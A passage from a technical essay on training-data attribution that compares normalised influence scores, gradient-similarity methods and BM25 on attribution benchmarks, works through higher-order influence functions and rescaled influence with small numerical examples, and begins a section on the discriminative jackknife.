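Gradient cosine similarity leaves out the Hessian and divides the product of the two gradients by both of their lengths:

$$\frac{g_{\text{test}}^\top g_i}{\|g_{\text{test}}\|\,\|g_i\|}.$$

Only one of the two lengths, $\|g_i\|$, affects the ranking. Without the Hessian, the score does not account for the rest of the training data, so directions of high and low curvature count equally.

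Hammoudeh and Lowd came to normalisation from computer security. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022), they try to work out which prediction an attacker meant to change by planting examples in the training data. Once a model has learned the planted examples, their loss is low and their gradients are short, so plain influence can rank them far down. Renormalised influence keeps the inverse Hessian in the numerator and divides by the ordinary length of the training gradient:

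$$\frac{g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} g_i}{\|g_i\|}.$$

Hammoudeh and Lowd report that dividing by gradient size improves influence estimates, often by an order of magnitude or more, with or without an attacker. The division moves high-loss outliers down the list, as Barshan and colleagues wanted, and low-loss examples up, as Hammoudeh and Lowd wanted.

Renormalised influence leaves curvature out of its denominator, so it can rank another training example above an exact copy of the test example. With the Hessian $\text{diag}(1, 4)$ from the earlier worked example and a test gradient of $(1, 1)$, an exact copy scores $1.25/\sqrt{2} = 0.88$, while a training example with gradient $(1, 0)$ scores 1. Gradient cosine and $\ell$-RelatIF always rank an exact copy first. Since $\|g_i\|$ depends on the units of the parameters, changing the units can reorder the examples under both gradient cosine and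 renormalised influence.

TrackStar, which Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, developed for searching whole pretraining corpora, processes each gradient before comparing it:

$$\bar G(z) = \frac{G(z)}{\|G(z)\|}, \qquad G(z) = R^{-1/2} P\,\frac{\nabla\ell(z,\theta)}{\sqrt{V}}.$$

$V$ holds the typical squared size of each entry of the gradient, which the optimiser already tracks during training. Dividing the gradient by the square root of $V$ stops a few large entries from dominating. The random matrix $P$ compresses the result to 65,536 numbers, and $R$ approximates the Hessian of the compressed gradients. The score is the dot product of $\bar G(z_{\text{test}})$ and $\bar G(z_i)$. Chang and colleagues describe the scaling to length 1 as equivalent to $\ell$-RelatIF.

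However, $R$ depends on the queries as well as the curvature of the training loss. It is a weighted average of a matrix computed from training gradients and one computed from query gradients, with 90% or 99% of the weight on the queries. The queries in a task share a template, such as "is located in the following country", and without this mixture, passages that mimic the template kept coming up. The mixture shrinks the thousand or so directions most typical of the queries. TrackStar therefore discounts an example's general influence on the task, as well as its general influence on the model. A passage that helped the model answer questions about countries in general will get little credit for any one answer.

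The grammar study *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* stays closest to the original. With $B$ for the damped EK-FAC approximation to the inverse Hessian, its score is

$$r_i = \frac{q^\top B\,g_i}{\sqrt{g_i^\top B\,g_i}}.$$

Here $q$ is the gradient of an objective for a whole grammatical phenomenon. The objective uses 307 to 462 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and falls as the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability relative to the other. So $r_i$ scores a training sentence by its effect on a general preference, and averaging hides the effects on single predictions. EK-FAC also omits interactions between layers in both the numerator and the denominator.

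### Long passages and short fragments

Chang and colleagues measured how much scaling to unit length contributes. They gave 5,415 factual prompts to a model with 8 billion parameters and searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for the sources of the answers. Their first measure was mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when a sentence stating the fact always comes first and 0.5 when it always comes second. For the second, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved sentence and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer, averaged over the top ten sentences.

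With plain gradient products, the reciprocal rank was 0.064 and the extra training step raised the probability of the right answer by 0.35%. Scaling the gradients to unit length improved these figures to 0.266 and 0.65%. The gap was wider on 365 million passages of web text, where scaling improved the reciprocal rank from 0.003 to 0.252 and the increase in probability from 0.04% to 1.95%. The unscaled searches often returned long, irrelevant passages, because long passages tend to have large gradients.

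The gain on the second measure is surprising because the extra training step, unlike RelatIF, doesn't limit an example's effect on the whole model, so examples with long gradients should have done well. Chang and colleagues conclude that normalising removes noise, which suggests that at this scale gradient length carries little useful information about a particular answer.

Scaling can also err in the opposite direction, by favouring very short texts. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) scaled all their gradients to unit length and found that 22% of the top-ten results for factual queries were fragments without a proper verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They blame the scaling, because a single mention of the right name accounts for much of the gradient in a very short text, and scaling gives that mention as much weight as a whole paragraph.

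### Resemblance and effect

People judge explanatory examples by their relevance and faithfulness. An example is relevant if a person can see its connection to the prediction, and faithful if removing it and retraining the model would change the prediction. These two standards can disagree even for a model with one parameter.

Suppose the model is a line through the origin, $y = \theta x$, fitted by least squares to the points (1, 2), (5, 4) and (10, 23). The best slope is 2, so the model predicts 2 at $x = 1$. The table shows how that prediction changes when one point is left out.

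| Point removed | New prediction at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 |
| (5, 4) | 2.30 |
| (10, 23) | 0.85 |

Removing the point (1, 2) changes nothing, because the line fitted to the other two points already passes through it. Most people would still pick this point as the explanation, since its input matches the query and its output matches the prediction. The point (10, 23) looks least like the query, but removing it reduces the prediction by more than half.

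Plain influence correctly gives (1, 2) a score of zero. But if that point were (1, 2.001), its gradient would be tiny but not zero, and RelatIF would give it the same score as (10, 23), because normalising a gradient in a one-parameter model leaves only its sign. Normalisation can therefore make the chosen examples look more relevant while making them less faithful.

### Tests that reward resemblance

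Early evaluations mostly checked relevance, which is easier to test because it needs no retraining. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) proposed minimal requirements in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*. In the identical class test, the top-ranked training example must belong to the class that the model predicted. In the harder identical subclass test, they merge the original classes into a few broad ones, train a model on the broad labels, and require the top example to come from the same original class as the test image. For example, if a model trained only on the labels "animal" and "vehicle" classifies a picture of a cat as an animal, the top example should be another cat, because a frog would not make sense as an explanation.

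Gradient cosine did best in the tests of Hanawa and colleagues, but a method can pass the class test by returning any training image with the predicted label, even if the model learned nothing from that image. With $C$ equally common classes, a random choice passes with probability $1/C$, as *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) points out. The tests also count it as a failure when a method returns a frog image to explain why a cat image was classified as a cat, even if the model learned the relevant class boundary from that frog image.

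Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, asked whether influence functions are worth the computation for text. They compared influence scores, computed with and without the Hessian, to simple measures of similarity between training and test texts. They used two data sets, one of them film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative. The simple measures did about as well as the influence scores.

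In *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) later compared RelatIF with plain influence, TracIn and datamodels. The datamodels method retrains on many subsets of the data and fits a linear model to the results. Using pictures of dogs and fish, the researchers measured relevance as the similarity between the embeddings of the test image and the chosen images. They measured distinguishability by how much the explanations of two random test images overlap.

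For correctness they turned to text messages, and relabelled the training data so that it followed a known rule. One rule made every message in French spam. Once the model had learned the rule, an explanation of a French message should consist of other French messages, and correctness is the share that meets this condition. These are the results for explanations of five examples:

| | Relevance | Overlap | Correctness |
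|---|---|---|---|
| Plain influence | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Datamodels | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| RelatIF | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

Of the three methods, RelatIF is the most relevant and the most varied, but by far the least correct. Nematov and colleagues explain that messages that follow or break a planted rule often have high loss, and RelatIF penalises high-loss examples. When a prediction depends on such examples, the penalty removes them from the explanation.

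I would expect the true gap to be smaller, though, for a reason in the design.

Correctness is averaged over only the messages that meet the rule's condition, so a method that returned the same five French outliers for every message, French or English, would get a perfect score. Part of plain influence's 0.80 may come from its tendency to return the same outliers for many messages, which RelatIF was designed to reduce. Nematov and colleagues also did not remove the chosen messages and retrain, so their correctness is a stricter kind of relevance and does not establish faithfulness.

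In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared gradients instead of embeddings. They fine-tuned three language models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, chose ten training examples for each of 1,000 test texts, and measured how well a weighted average of the ten gradients could reproduce the test text's gradient. A score of 0 decibels is no better than guessing a gradient of zero. The ten most influential examples according to DataInf, a fast approximation to influence functions, scored −22.9. Ten random examples scored −2.6, and the ten that shared the most words with the test text scored +22.2.

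These poor results for influence depend on the constraint that the weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, so ten gradients that point in exactly the right direction still fail if they are much longer than the test gradient. The ten least influential examples scored −0.14, almost the same as a gradient of zero would, and very short gradients would produce such a score. Schoenegger and Roth did not test RelatIF, and they stress that relevance in their sense is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

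### Text search as a rival

The word-matching method that did so well there is BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It doesn't use the model or its gradients, so it would rank the documents the same way for a model that had never seen them.

Chang and colleagues found that whether BM25 or TrackStar does better depends on the measure. On the Wikipedia sentences, BM25 was much better at finding sentences that state the fact, with a reciprocal rank of 0.592 compared with TrackStar's 0.365. But one training step on TrackStar's sentences raised the probability of the right answer by 0.90%, compared with 0.41% for BM25's and 0.52% for sentences known to state the fact. On web text, the increases were 2.11% for TrackStar and 0.83% for BM25.

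Testing with an extra training step favours TrackStar, because the effect of one small step depends on how well two gradients align, which is nearly what TrackStar computes. The test also measures the effect of training a finished model on a text again, which could differ from the effect of removing the text before training.

Two of TrackStar's top passages look irrelevant, but only an experiment could show whether either one influenced the model's answer. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about a different man called Alemayehu, a professor in California. The passage doesn't state the fact, but a model that links the name to Ethiopia could have used that link to guess. For the city where Cadillac was founded, the top passage was an announcement for a podcast about comics and video games, which Chang and colleagues count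 as noise. TrackStar's passages stated the fact more often as models grew and trained for longer, so the passages that state a fact and those that influence the answer may overlap more in more capable models.

Retraining gives stronger evidence. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* set aside the sentences that contain the construction and removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus. Models trained without these 60,000 sentences lost more accuracy than models trained without random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for every phenomenon and all five starting models, with a median extra loss of about 12 percentage points. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 also reduced accuracy less than removing the highest-scoring ones.

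The influential sentences shared few words with the test sentences, and their BM25 scores were about half those of the sentences that BM25 selected. But they often had part of the right grammatical structure. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" supported the agreement of "themselves" with a distant subject. This is good evidence that a relative score can find real causes that word matching misses. However, it comes from groups of 60,000 examples, while an explanation for a person might contain five.

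### Two controlled evaluations from 2026

Sindlinger and colleagues first used retraining to find predictions that depended on a known group of training sentences. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others on the same text with one grammatical phenomenon or one set of facts filtered out. They kept only the queries that the model trained on the full text got right and the model trained on the filtered text got wrong. The removed sentences must have mattered as a group for these queries, so a good attribution method should rank them highly.

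The comparison covered three methods, all with unit-length gradients: GradSim, which is gradient cosine on compressed gradients, TrackStar, and K-FAC. For each training sentence, they subtracted its influence on the wrong version of the query from its influence on the right one, and counted how many of the top ten came from the filtered set. The share reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", about 51% for word order in questions and for words like "anymore" that need a negative context, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". K-FAC did best on all four phenomena and GradSim was consistently the weakest, so discarding curvature hurts performance. Because every method used unit-length gradients, the comparison can't show what normalisation contributed.

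BM25 found the right sentences for reflexives every time, which is unsurprising when the deciding word is "himself". It did as well as the best influence method on word order in questions and worse on everything else, including facts. Facts are a hard test for BM25 because subtracting "Paris is in Germany" from "Paris is in France" leaves it only "France" to search for. It did substantially better when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence alone.

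Influence did poorly on facts too, with at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioning both parts of the fact. For models trained on Wikipedia and scored with K-FAC, 66% of the top results mentioned only one part, such as Paris without France. Some of these sentences may still have affected the prediction, since a model can guess an answer from how common it is. Filtering out the sentences about a fact also lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, which suggests that the models could often get the answer in other ways. These figures come from a single training run for each setting.

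In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on documents about made-up functions that always return the same value and made-up rules for sorting objects. Because the facts were invented, only those documents could have taught the model the answers. They varied the number of documents per fact and added distractors, which were worded like the queries but about something irrelevant. They measured recall, the share of a fact's $N$ supporting documents that appears in the top $N$.

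With one document per function, TRAK had a recall of about 0.9 and EK-FAC 0.70. With 50 documents, TRAK's recall fell below 0.1 and EK-FAC's fell to 0.45. Distractors reduced TRAK to zero at every setting, and no other gradient method exceeded 0.35 on the functions. BM25 performed well throughout, helped by each function's unique name.

The fall in recall with repetition is not wholly an error, because recall counts all 50 documents as right answers even though each one, like a duplicate photograph, may have a leave-one-out effect close to zero.

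Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to what happens inside a document. Its gradient is a sum over tokens, and the few tokens that carry the fact can get lost in the total. Once the model has learned the fact, it predicts those tokens with a probability $p$ close to 1, which shrinks their gradients further. RelatIF cannot undo this, since it divides the document's gradient only after the tokens have been added together. Yu and colleagues replace the usual loss, $-\log p$, with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The gradients of the two losses are related by

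$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\tfrac{p}{1-p}\right),$$

so the change amounts to dividing each token's gradient by $1-p$. A token with $p = 0.99$ then counts 100 times as much as before, and one with $p = 0.01$ hardly changes. The score discards how well the model predicts each token, and with it the factor $1-p$ that TRAK includes on purpose.

In one setting with distractors and 50 documents per function, plain gradient products had a recall of 0.01. The new loss raised recall to 0.35, averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised it to 0.30, and using both raised it to 1.00.

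The new loss also helped on a test of faithfulness, in which Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents from an existing set of real facts, retrained the model and measured the drop in accuracy. At the largest number of removals, the new loss increased that drop from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC when combined with the ten-token average. Giving more weight to well-learned material made the selections more faithful here, whereas RelatIF's similar correction made them less faithful on the planted spam rules. This may be because the decisive tokens in a well-learned fact have low loss, while messages that break a labelling rule have high loss.

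Results for BM25 also conflict across other benchmarks. Yu and colleagues note that it beats gradient methods on some but trails them on DATE-LM, a benchmark for language models, and that these benchmarks differ in their documents, queries and tasks all at once. Influence methods are more useful when the model has generalised from text with different wording than when the supporting document shares a rare word with the query, a case where BM25 is hard to beat.

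### What people make of the examples

People judge whether an example is relevant, so user studies should be the natural test, but few address influence. Barshan and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Zhou and colleagues, who selected training examples by influence, showed them next to the model's predictions and measured how much users trusted the model. That study predates RelatIF, and no published user study appears to test RelatIF.

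Research on example-based explanations in general has produced mixed results. A survey of user studies, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), lists one study in which examples helped to build trust. In another, people trusted rule-based explanations more than examples when making real decisions, but less on simplified substitute tasks. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) recruited 125 people online and compared explanations built from named concepts with sets of ten example images, but the images only illustrated a predicted class and had no connection to influence.

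*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), a survey, concludes that influential examples are harder to interpret than similar ones and that their effect on trust is unclear. Trust is also a poor measure of faithfulness. In the three-point model above, for example, almost anyone would find the point (1, 2) reassuring, even though the prediction does not depend on it.

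## Higher-order influence functions

For the data 0, 1, 2 and 9, the influence function estimated the mean without the 9 as 1.5, while the true value is 1. Normalisation cannot correct this error. Higher-order influence functions add the second and later derivatives to approximate the retrained model more closely. This correction and RelatIF's can shift a ranking in opposite directions.

### A Taylor series in one example's weight

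As before, $\theta(e)$ minimises the average training loss plus $e\,\ell(z_i,\theta)$. Write $I_1, I_2, I_3,\dots$ for its first, second and third derivatives at $e=0$, and so on. These are vectors with one entry per parameter, and $I_1$ is the familiar $-H^{-1}g_i$. The Taylor series is

$$\theta(e) = \theta^* + e\,I_1 + \frac{e^2}{2}I_2 + \frac{e^3}{6}I_3 + \dots$$

Removing $z_i$ means setting $e=-1/n$, which gives

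$$\theta_{-i} = \theta^* - \frac{I_1}{n} + \frac{I_2}{2n^2} - \frac{I_3}{6n^3} + \dots$$

Statisticians call this a von Mises expansion. It extends the Taylor series to functions of a distribution, and trained parameters are a function of the data distribution. *Discriminative Jackknife* (Alaa and van der Schaar, 2020) used it to estimate the parameters of all $n$ leave-one-out models in order to construct prediction intervals.

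The terms alternate in sign, as in the appendix of Alaa and van der Schaar, but the algorithm in that paper's main text subtracts every term. For the mean, subtracting them all would move the estimate from 1.5 to 1.875, further from the true value of 1.

"Higher-order influence function" has another meaning in statistics, dating back to work by Robins and colleagues in 2008. They wanted to estimate quantities that depend on an unknown population, such as the square of its mean. Squaring the sample mean of 0, 1, 2 and 9 gives 9, but this method overestimates on average because it also squares the random error in the sample mean. Averaging the products of all pairs of different observations gives 4.83 and avoids this bias. The correction is second-order because it uses pairs of observations.

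Both meanings come from the von Mises expansion, and Alaa and van der Schaar cite Robins and colleagues for theirs. But Robins and colleagues expand from an estimated distribution to the true one to remove bias, while attribution methods expand from the full training data to the data without some example. Results about one expansion therefore do not carry over to the other.

### Deriving the second-order term

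Differentiating the zero-gradient condition a second time gives $I_2$. Write $L$ for the average training loss and $\ell_i$ for the loss on $z_i$. After one differentiation the condition is

$$\left(\nabla^2 L + e\,\nabla^2\ell_i\right)\frac{d\theta}{de} + \nabla\ell_i = 0,$$

with every derivative of the loss taken at $\theta(e)$. Three things in this equation change with $e$: the factor $e$ itself, the parameters at which we evaluate the losses, and $d\theta/de$. Differentiating all of them and setting $e=0$ gives

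$$T[I_1, I_1] + 2H_i I_1 + H I_2 = 0.$$

Here $H_i$ is the Hessian of the loss on $z_i$ alone. $T$ is the third derivative of the average training loss, and $T[I_1,I_1]$ applies it to $I_1$ twice, which leaves a vector. The factor of 2 appears because $H_iI_1$ arises in two ways: once from the explicit $e$ in the bracket, and once because the gradient of $z_i$ changes as the parameters move. Solving for $I_2$,

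$$I_2 = -H^{-1}\left(T[I_1,I_1] + 2H_iI_1\right).$$

The term with $H_i$ corrects for the curvature lost when the example is removed, and the term with $T$ for the change in the other examples' curvature as the parameters move.

For the mean, the loss is quadratic, so $T=0$ and both Hessians equal 1. The value 9 has gradient $-6$, so $I_1 = 6$ and $I_2=-12$. The second-order estimate is $3 - 6/4 - 12/32 = 1.125$.

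Now take a model for counts, known as a Poisson model, with loss $\exp(t) - yt$ for a count $y$. Its prediction is $\exp(t)$, so the best fit to the same four numbers is again a prediction of 3, or $t = \ln 3 = 1.099$. Without the 9, the best prediction is 1 and $t$ is exactly 0. At the original fit, $H$, $H_i$ and $T$ all equal 3, so $I_1 = 2$ and

$$I_2 = -\tfrac{1}{3}\left(3\cdot 2^2 + 2\cdot 3\cdot 2\right) = -8.$$

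| Estimated fit without the 9 | Mean | Poisson model |
|---|---|---|
| First order | 1.5 | 0.599 |
| Second order without the third-derivative term | 1.125 | 0.474 |
| Second order in full | 1.125 | 0.349 |
| Retraining | 1 | 0 |

In the Poisson model, the third-derivative term makes up half of the second-order correction. An approximation that omits it is therefore not really second-order unless the loss is quadratic or the term is small.

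### When the third derivative matters

The two best-known machine-learning versions omit the third-derivative term. Alaa and van der Schaar derive the full formula in their appendix, but the approximation in their main text keeps only the term with $H_i$. Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, assume that the third derivative is small and report that this roughly held in their experiments with cross-entropy loss.

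A classifier with a single parameter shows when to trust that assumption. Suppose the model ignores its inputs and learns only the log-odds of a class that makes up a share $q$ of the data. For an example of that class, the full second derivative is $-1/q^2$, and dropping the third-derivative term leaves $-2/q$. The omitted part is a fraction $1-2q$ of the whole, which is zero for balanced classes but 98% for a class that makes up 1% of the data. In that case the shortcut adds almost nothing to the first-order estimate. Rare cases are often the ones whose influence people most want to know, so I think this limitation is more serious than a good result on balanced data would suggest.

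The term is omitted to save computation. For a model with $p$ parameters, $T$ has $p^3$ entries, but software can compute $T[I_1,I_1]$ without building $T$, as the second derivative of the training gradient in the direction $I_1$. However, this is a derivative of the average loss over all the data, so each example to be scored requires a pass through the training set (or a large sample of it), whereas $H_iI_1$ involves only the example itself.

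Each higher-order derivative is also $-H^{-1}$ times a combination of lower-order influences and derivatives of the loss, so the same inverse can be reused at every order. Alaa and van der Schaar approximate the higher derivatives of the loss one coordinate at a time, which makes the amount of computation proportional to the number of examples, parameters and orders. They still describe their method as limited to relatively small networks.

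### Conditions and error bounds

Taylor's theorem bounds what is left over. If $\theta^{(m)}_{-i}$ is the estimate with $m$ derivatives, then

$$\left\|\theta_{-i} - \theta^{(m)}_{-i}\right\| \le \frac{1}{(m+1)!\,n^{m+1}}\ \max_{-1/n\le e\le 0}\left\|\frac{d^{\,m+1}\theta}{de^{\,m+1}}\right\|.$$

This holds if the loss has $m+2$ continuous derivatives and the Hessian of the reweighted loss stays positive definite from $e=0$ to $e=-1/n$. The minimum then moves along a smooth path. A retrained neural network may instead end up in a different minimum, and derivatives of any order at the old minimum would not predict that.

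The condition on the whole path can fail even when the start of the path looks fine. If we fit the Poisson model to 0, 0, 0 and 9 and then remove the 9, the first-order estimate is $t=0.061$, which looks ordinary. But the remaining data are all zeros, so the loss keeps falling as $t$ goes to minus infinity, and the retrained model has no finite best fit.

The rate at which extra terms reduce the error also varies. For the mean of 0, 1, 2 and 9, each additional order cuts the error to a quarter. In the Poisson model the error falls more slowly. The third-, fourth- and fifth-order estimates are 0.213, 0.135 and 0.088, and the exact value is 0.

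Giordano, Jordan and Broderick treated the general case in 2019 under the name of the higher-order infinitesimal jackknife. They allow any change to the weights $w$ of all the examples, so the first derivative becomes a sum over examples and the second a sum over pairs:

$$\sum_a \frac{\partial\theta}{\partial w_a}\Delta w_a, \qquad \sum_{a,b}\frac{\partial^2\theta}{\partial w_a\,\partial w_b}\Delta w_a\,\Delta w_b.$$

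According to Basu and colleagues, the work provides finite-sample error bounds and a recursive procedure for computing these derivatives, but no experiments on practical machine learning models.

Such bounds can be large despite the factor $1/n^{m+1}$, because the derivatives contain repeated inverse Hessians and can be enormous when the data barely constrain some directions in parameter space. The second-order term for one example is usually negligible with 50,000 examples and a handful of parameters, but it may not be when there are as many parameters as examples.

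### Removing groups of examples

Errors grow quickly when several examples go at once. For a group $U$ with $k$ members, the first-order influence is just the sum of the individual influences, $I_1(U)=\sum_{i\in U} I_1(z_i)$. The second-order term is

$$I_2(U) = -H^{-1}\left(T[I_1(U),I_1(U)] + 2\sum_{i\in U}\sum_{j\in U}H_i\,I_1(z_j)\right).$$

The double sum has $k^2$ entries, so the second-order correction scales with $k^2/n^2$, while the first-order change scales with $k/n$. The correction therefore grows relative to the first-order change as a larger share of the data is removed. The entries with $i\ne j$ are interactions. Removing $z_i$ takes away some curvature, which changes how far removing $z_j$ moves the parameters.

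In the four-number example, removing the 2 raises the mean by 0.33 and removing the 9 lowers it by 2. Adding these exact effects predicts a mean of 1.33 after removing both, but the remaining numbers, 0 and 1, have a mean of 0.5. Even exact leave-one-out effects do not add up to the effect of removing a group, so the five examples with the largest individual effects may not be the group of five with the largest combined effect.

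First-order estimates can still be useful for comparing groups. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that the estimated effects of many kinds of groups correlated surprisingly well with the actual effects, although the absolute and relative errors were large. Their theory shows that this correlation need not hold in general. It does hold for the mean when the groups are of equal size. If a share $p$ of the data is removed, the first-order estimate is $1-p$ times the true change, so it understates every effect but ranks equal-sized groups correctly.

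Basu and colleagues derive their second-order formula along a different path. They keep the total weight fixed, so that the remaining examples gain weight as the group loses it. Let $\bar H_U$ be the average Hessian of the group's members. For removal, their expansion gives

$$\Delta\theta \approx d + \frac{p}{1-p}\left(H^{-1}\bar H_U\,d - d\right), \qquad d = \frac{1}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\sum_{i\in U}g_i.$$

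The factor $1/(1-p)$ in $d$ already fixes the underestimate for the mean. The second part depends on the difference between the group's average curvature and that of the whole data set, and vanishes when the two are the same. (The theorem as printed adds the two terms with the signs for doubling the group's weight instead of removing it. The expanded formula that the paper uses to select groups has the right signs for removal.)

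They tested the formula on logistic regression by removing groups of training examples, retraining, and correlating the estimated effect on one misclassified test example with the actual effect. One data set was synthetic, with 10,000 points and five features, and the other was MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. Some groups were random and contained up to 60% of the data, and others were coherent, with all members from one class.

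The second-order term made little difference for small random groups, but it improved the correlation by more than 55% when half of MNIST was removed at random. For coherent groups, the improvement was at least 15% at every size, which makes sense because examples of one class all push the parameters in similar directions. The term increased computation time modestly, from 16.7 to 28.2 seconds on average.

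A correlation ignores any constant factor, so these results give little evidence about whether the estimated sizes were right. Basu and colleagues also used the second-order formula to search for the most influential group of a given size. The groups they found had more influence than groups of the examples with the highest individual scores, but they measured that influence with the same formula. This confirms that the search worked, but not that retraining would show the same difference.

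The same 2020 experiments also tested a small neural network with two hidden layers, using groups of between 10% and 50% of MNIST. First- and second-order estimates were both too small, and neither correlated significantly with the results of retraining. The second-order estimates were only marginally better.

### Taking a Newton step instead

There is a simpler way to account for the missing curvature, which is to use the Hessian of the data that remain. Newton's method minimises a function by fitting a quadratic to it at the current point and jumping to the bottom. Applied to the loss without the group $U$, starting from $\theta^*$, one such step gives

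$$\theta_{\text{Newton}} = \theta^* + \Big(\sum_{j\notin U}H_j\Big)^{-1}\sum_{i\in U}g_i.$$

The influence function has the same form as the Newton step, but its sum includes the Hessians of all the examples. Expanding the Newton step as a series gives the first-order influence and every higher term that involves the Hessians of the removed examples, but omits the third and higher derivatives. One step is therefore exact for any quadratic loss but not for the Poisson model, where removing the 9 gives an error of 0.432. The error is 0.474 for the truncated second-order estimate and 0.349 for the full one. Repeating the Newton step reduces the error to 0.081 and then 0.003, because each step recomputes the Hessian at the new point.

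Pregibon noticed in 1981 that a single Newton step is very accurate for logistic regression. But each new group needs a new matrix inverse, and the estimate for a group is no longer the sum of the estimates for its members, so there is no quick way to search for influential groups.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose a compromise. They take the Newton step for each example separately and add up the results. In a generalised linear model, such as linear or logistic regression, the Hessian of one example has rank one, and the Newton step is then just the ordinary influence multiplied by a number:

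$$\frac{1}{1-h_i}, \qquad h_i = \frac{1}{n}\,s_i\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is the input and $h_i$ is its leverage, which lies between 0 and 1. The factor $s_i$ is 1 for least squares and $\hat y_i(1-\hat y_i)$ for logistic regression, where $\hat y_i$ is the predicted probability. In the four-number example every leverage is 1/4, so $1/(1-h_i)$ is 4/3 and the estimate for removing the 9 becomes exactly 1.

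In least squares, the factor $1/(1-h)$ is the ratio of an example's error after removal to its error before, where $h$ is the example's leverage. A high-leverage example pulls the fit towards itself, which makes its error smaller while it is in the training set. If its leverage is 0.9 and its error is 0.1, its error after removal is 1. Leverage also explains why $1/n$ is a poor guide to the size of the higher-order terms. In an unregularised regression with $d$ parameters, the leverages sum to $d$, so their average is $d/n$. With half as many parameters as examples, the average leverage is 0.5 and a typical factor is about 2.

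The table compares the methods on the removal of both 2 and 9.

| Method | Estimated mean |
|---|---|
| First-order influence | 1.75 |
| Second order for each example, then added | 1.44 |
| Rescaled influence | 1.33 |
| Second order for the group | 1.125 |
| Group formula of Basu and colleagues | 0.5 |
| One Newton step for the group | 0.5 |
| Retraining | 0.5 |

Rescaled influence correctly estimates the effect of removing each example on its own but omits the interactions between removals. Removing half the data is an extreme case, and the omission should matter less when the group is small and its members are largely unrelated.

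Rubinstein and Hopkins tested this with logistic regression on image, text and audio data. The inputs were mostly features from a pretrained network. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training set, either at random or in clusters of similar examples, and retrained. The rescaled estimates mostly agreed with retraining and with the full Newton step, while plain influence estimates were usually too small. The gap closed when examples greatly outnumbered parameters, and also under strong regularisation, which adds curvature that does not change when examples are removed.

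They also prove a bound on the gap between rescaled influence and the Newton step. The bound mainly requires that no single example dominates the curvature in any direction and that different examples' gradients and Hessians overlap little. In an informal analysis of least squares with random Gaussian inputs, the gap is of order $k^2\sqrt{d}/n^2$, which is small relative to the estimate when $k$ is well below $n/\sqrt d$. An earlier bound for first-order influence gives an error of order $k^2d^4/n^2$ in the same setting and only covers $k$ up to about $n/d^2$.

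If we ignore constants and logarithms, the new condition requires well under 212 removals for their data set of cat and dog pictures, with 9,600 examples and 2,048 parameters, while the old one does not cover even one. But a loose bound does not mean that the method is bad, and the new bound does not cover the distance from the Newton step to actual retraining. The experiments went up to 480 removals on this data set, more than the theory comfortably covers.

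Leverage helps explain why first-order estimates so often correlate with the true effects while underestimating them, a question Koh and colleagues had left open. If all the examples have similar leverage, plain influence is too small by roughly the same factor for each, so their order is preserved, but the order can change if leverage varies. On the cat and dog pictures, Rubinstein and Hopkins found that plain influence put groups of examples in the wrong order, while the rescaled version remained accurate.

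The same can happen with single examples. Suppose one has a plain score of 3 and a leverage of 0.1, and another has a score of 2 and a leverage of 0.6. Rescaling turns the scores into 3.3 and 5, so the second example overtakes the first. RelatIF tends to do the reverse, because it divides by the square root of self-influence, which high leverage raises. Some of the outlier dominance that RelatIF removes is therefore real, and plain influence understates it. In one test, Rubinstein and Hopkins added a mislabelled picture of a car to the training set of a classifier for cars and trucks. Plain influence tended to underestimate how much removing such a picture would change the model's prediction for it, and rescaled influence came much closer.

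All of these tests used logistic regression. For a deep network, rescaling would correct for the curvature lost when an example is removed, but not for training that stopped before reaching the minimum.

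## Prediction intervals from influence: the discriminative jackknife

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the true value with a chosen probability, so it indicates how wrong a single prediction, such as a house price of 300,000 dollars, might be. One way to build such a range is to use leave-one-out models, each trained on all but one of the $n$ training examples. The models' errors on their left-out examples show how wrong predictions tend to be, and the spread of their predictions for a new input shows how much the prediction depends on single training examples. Training all $n$ models usually takes too much compute, so Alaa and van der Schaar's method, the discriminative jackknife, estimates them with higher-order influence functions.

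### Coverage and discrimination

Alaa and van der Schaar want their intervals to have two properties. The first is coverage, the probability that the interval contains the true value. For an interval $C(x)$ around the prediction for input $x$, the requirement is

$$P\{y \in C(x)\} \ge 1-\alpha,$$

so a 90% target means $\alpha = 0.1$. This probability is an average over training sets and test examples, and it promises nothing about any particular kind of input.

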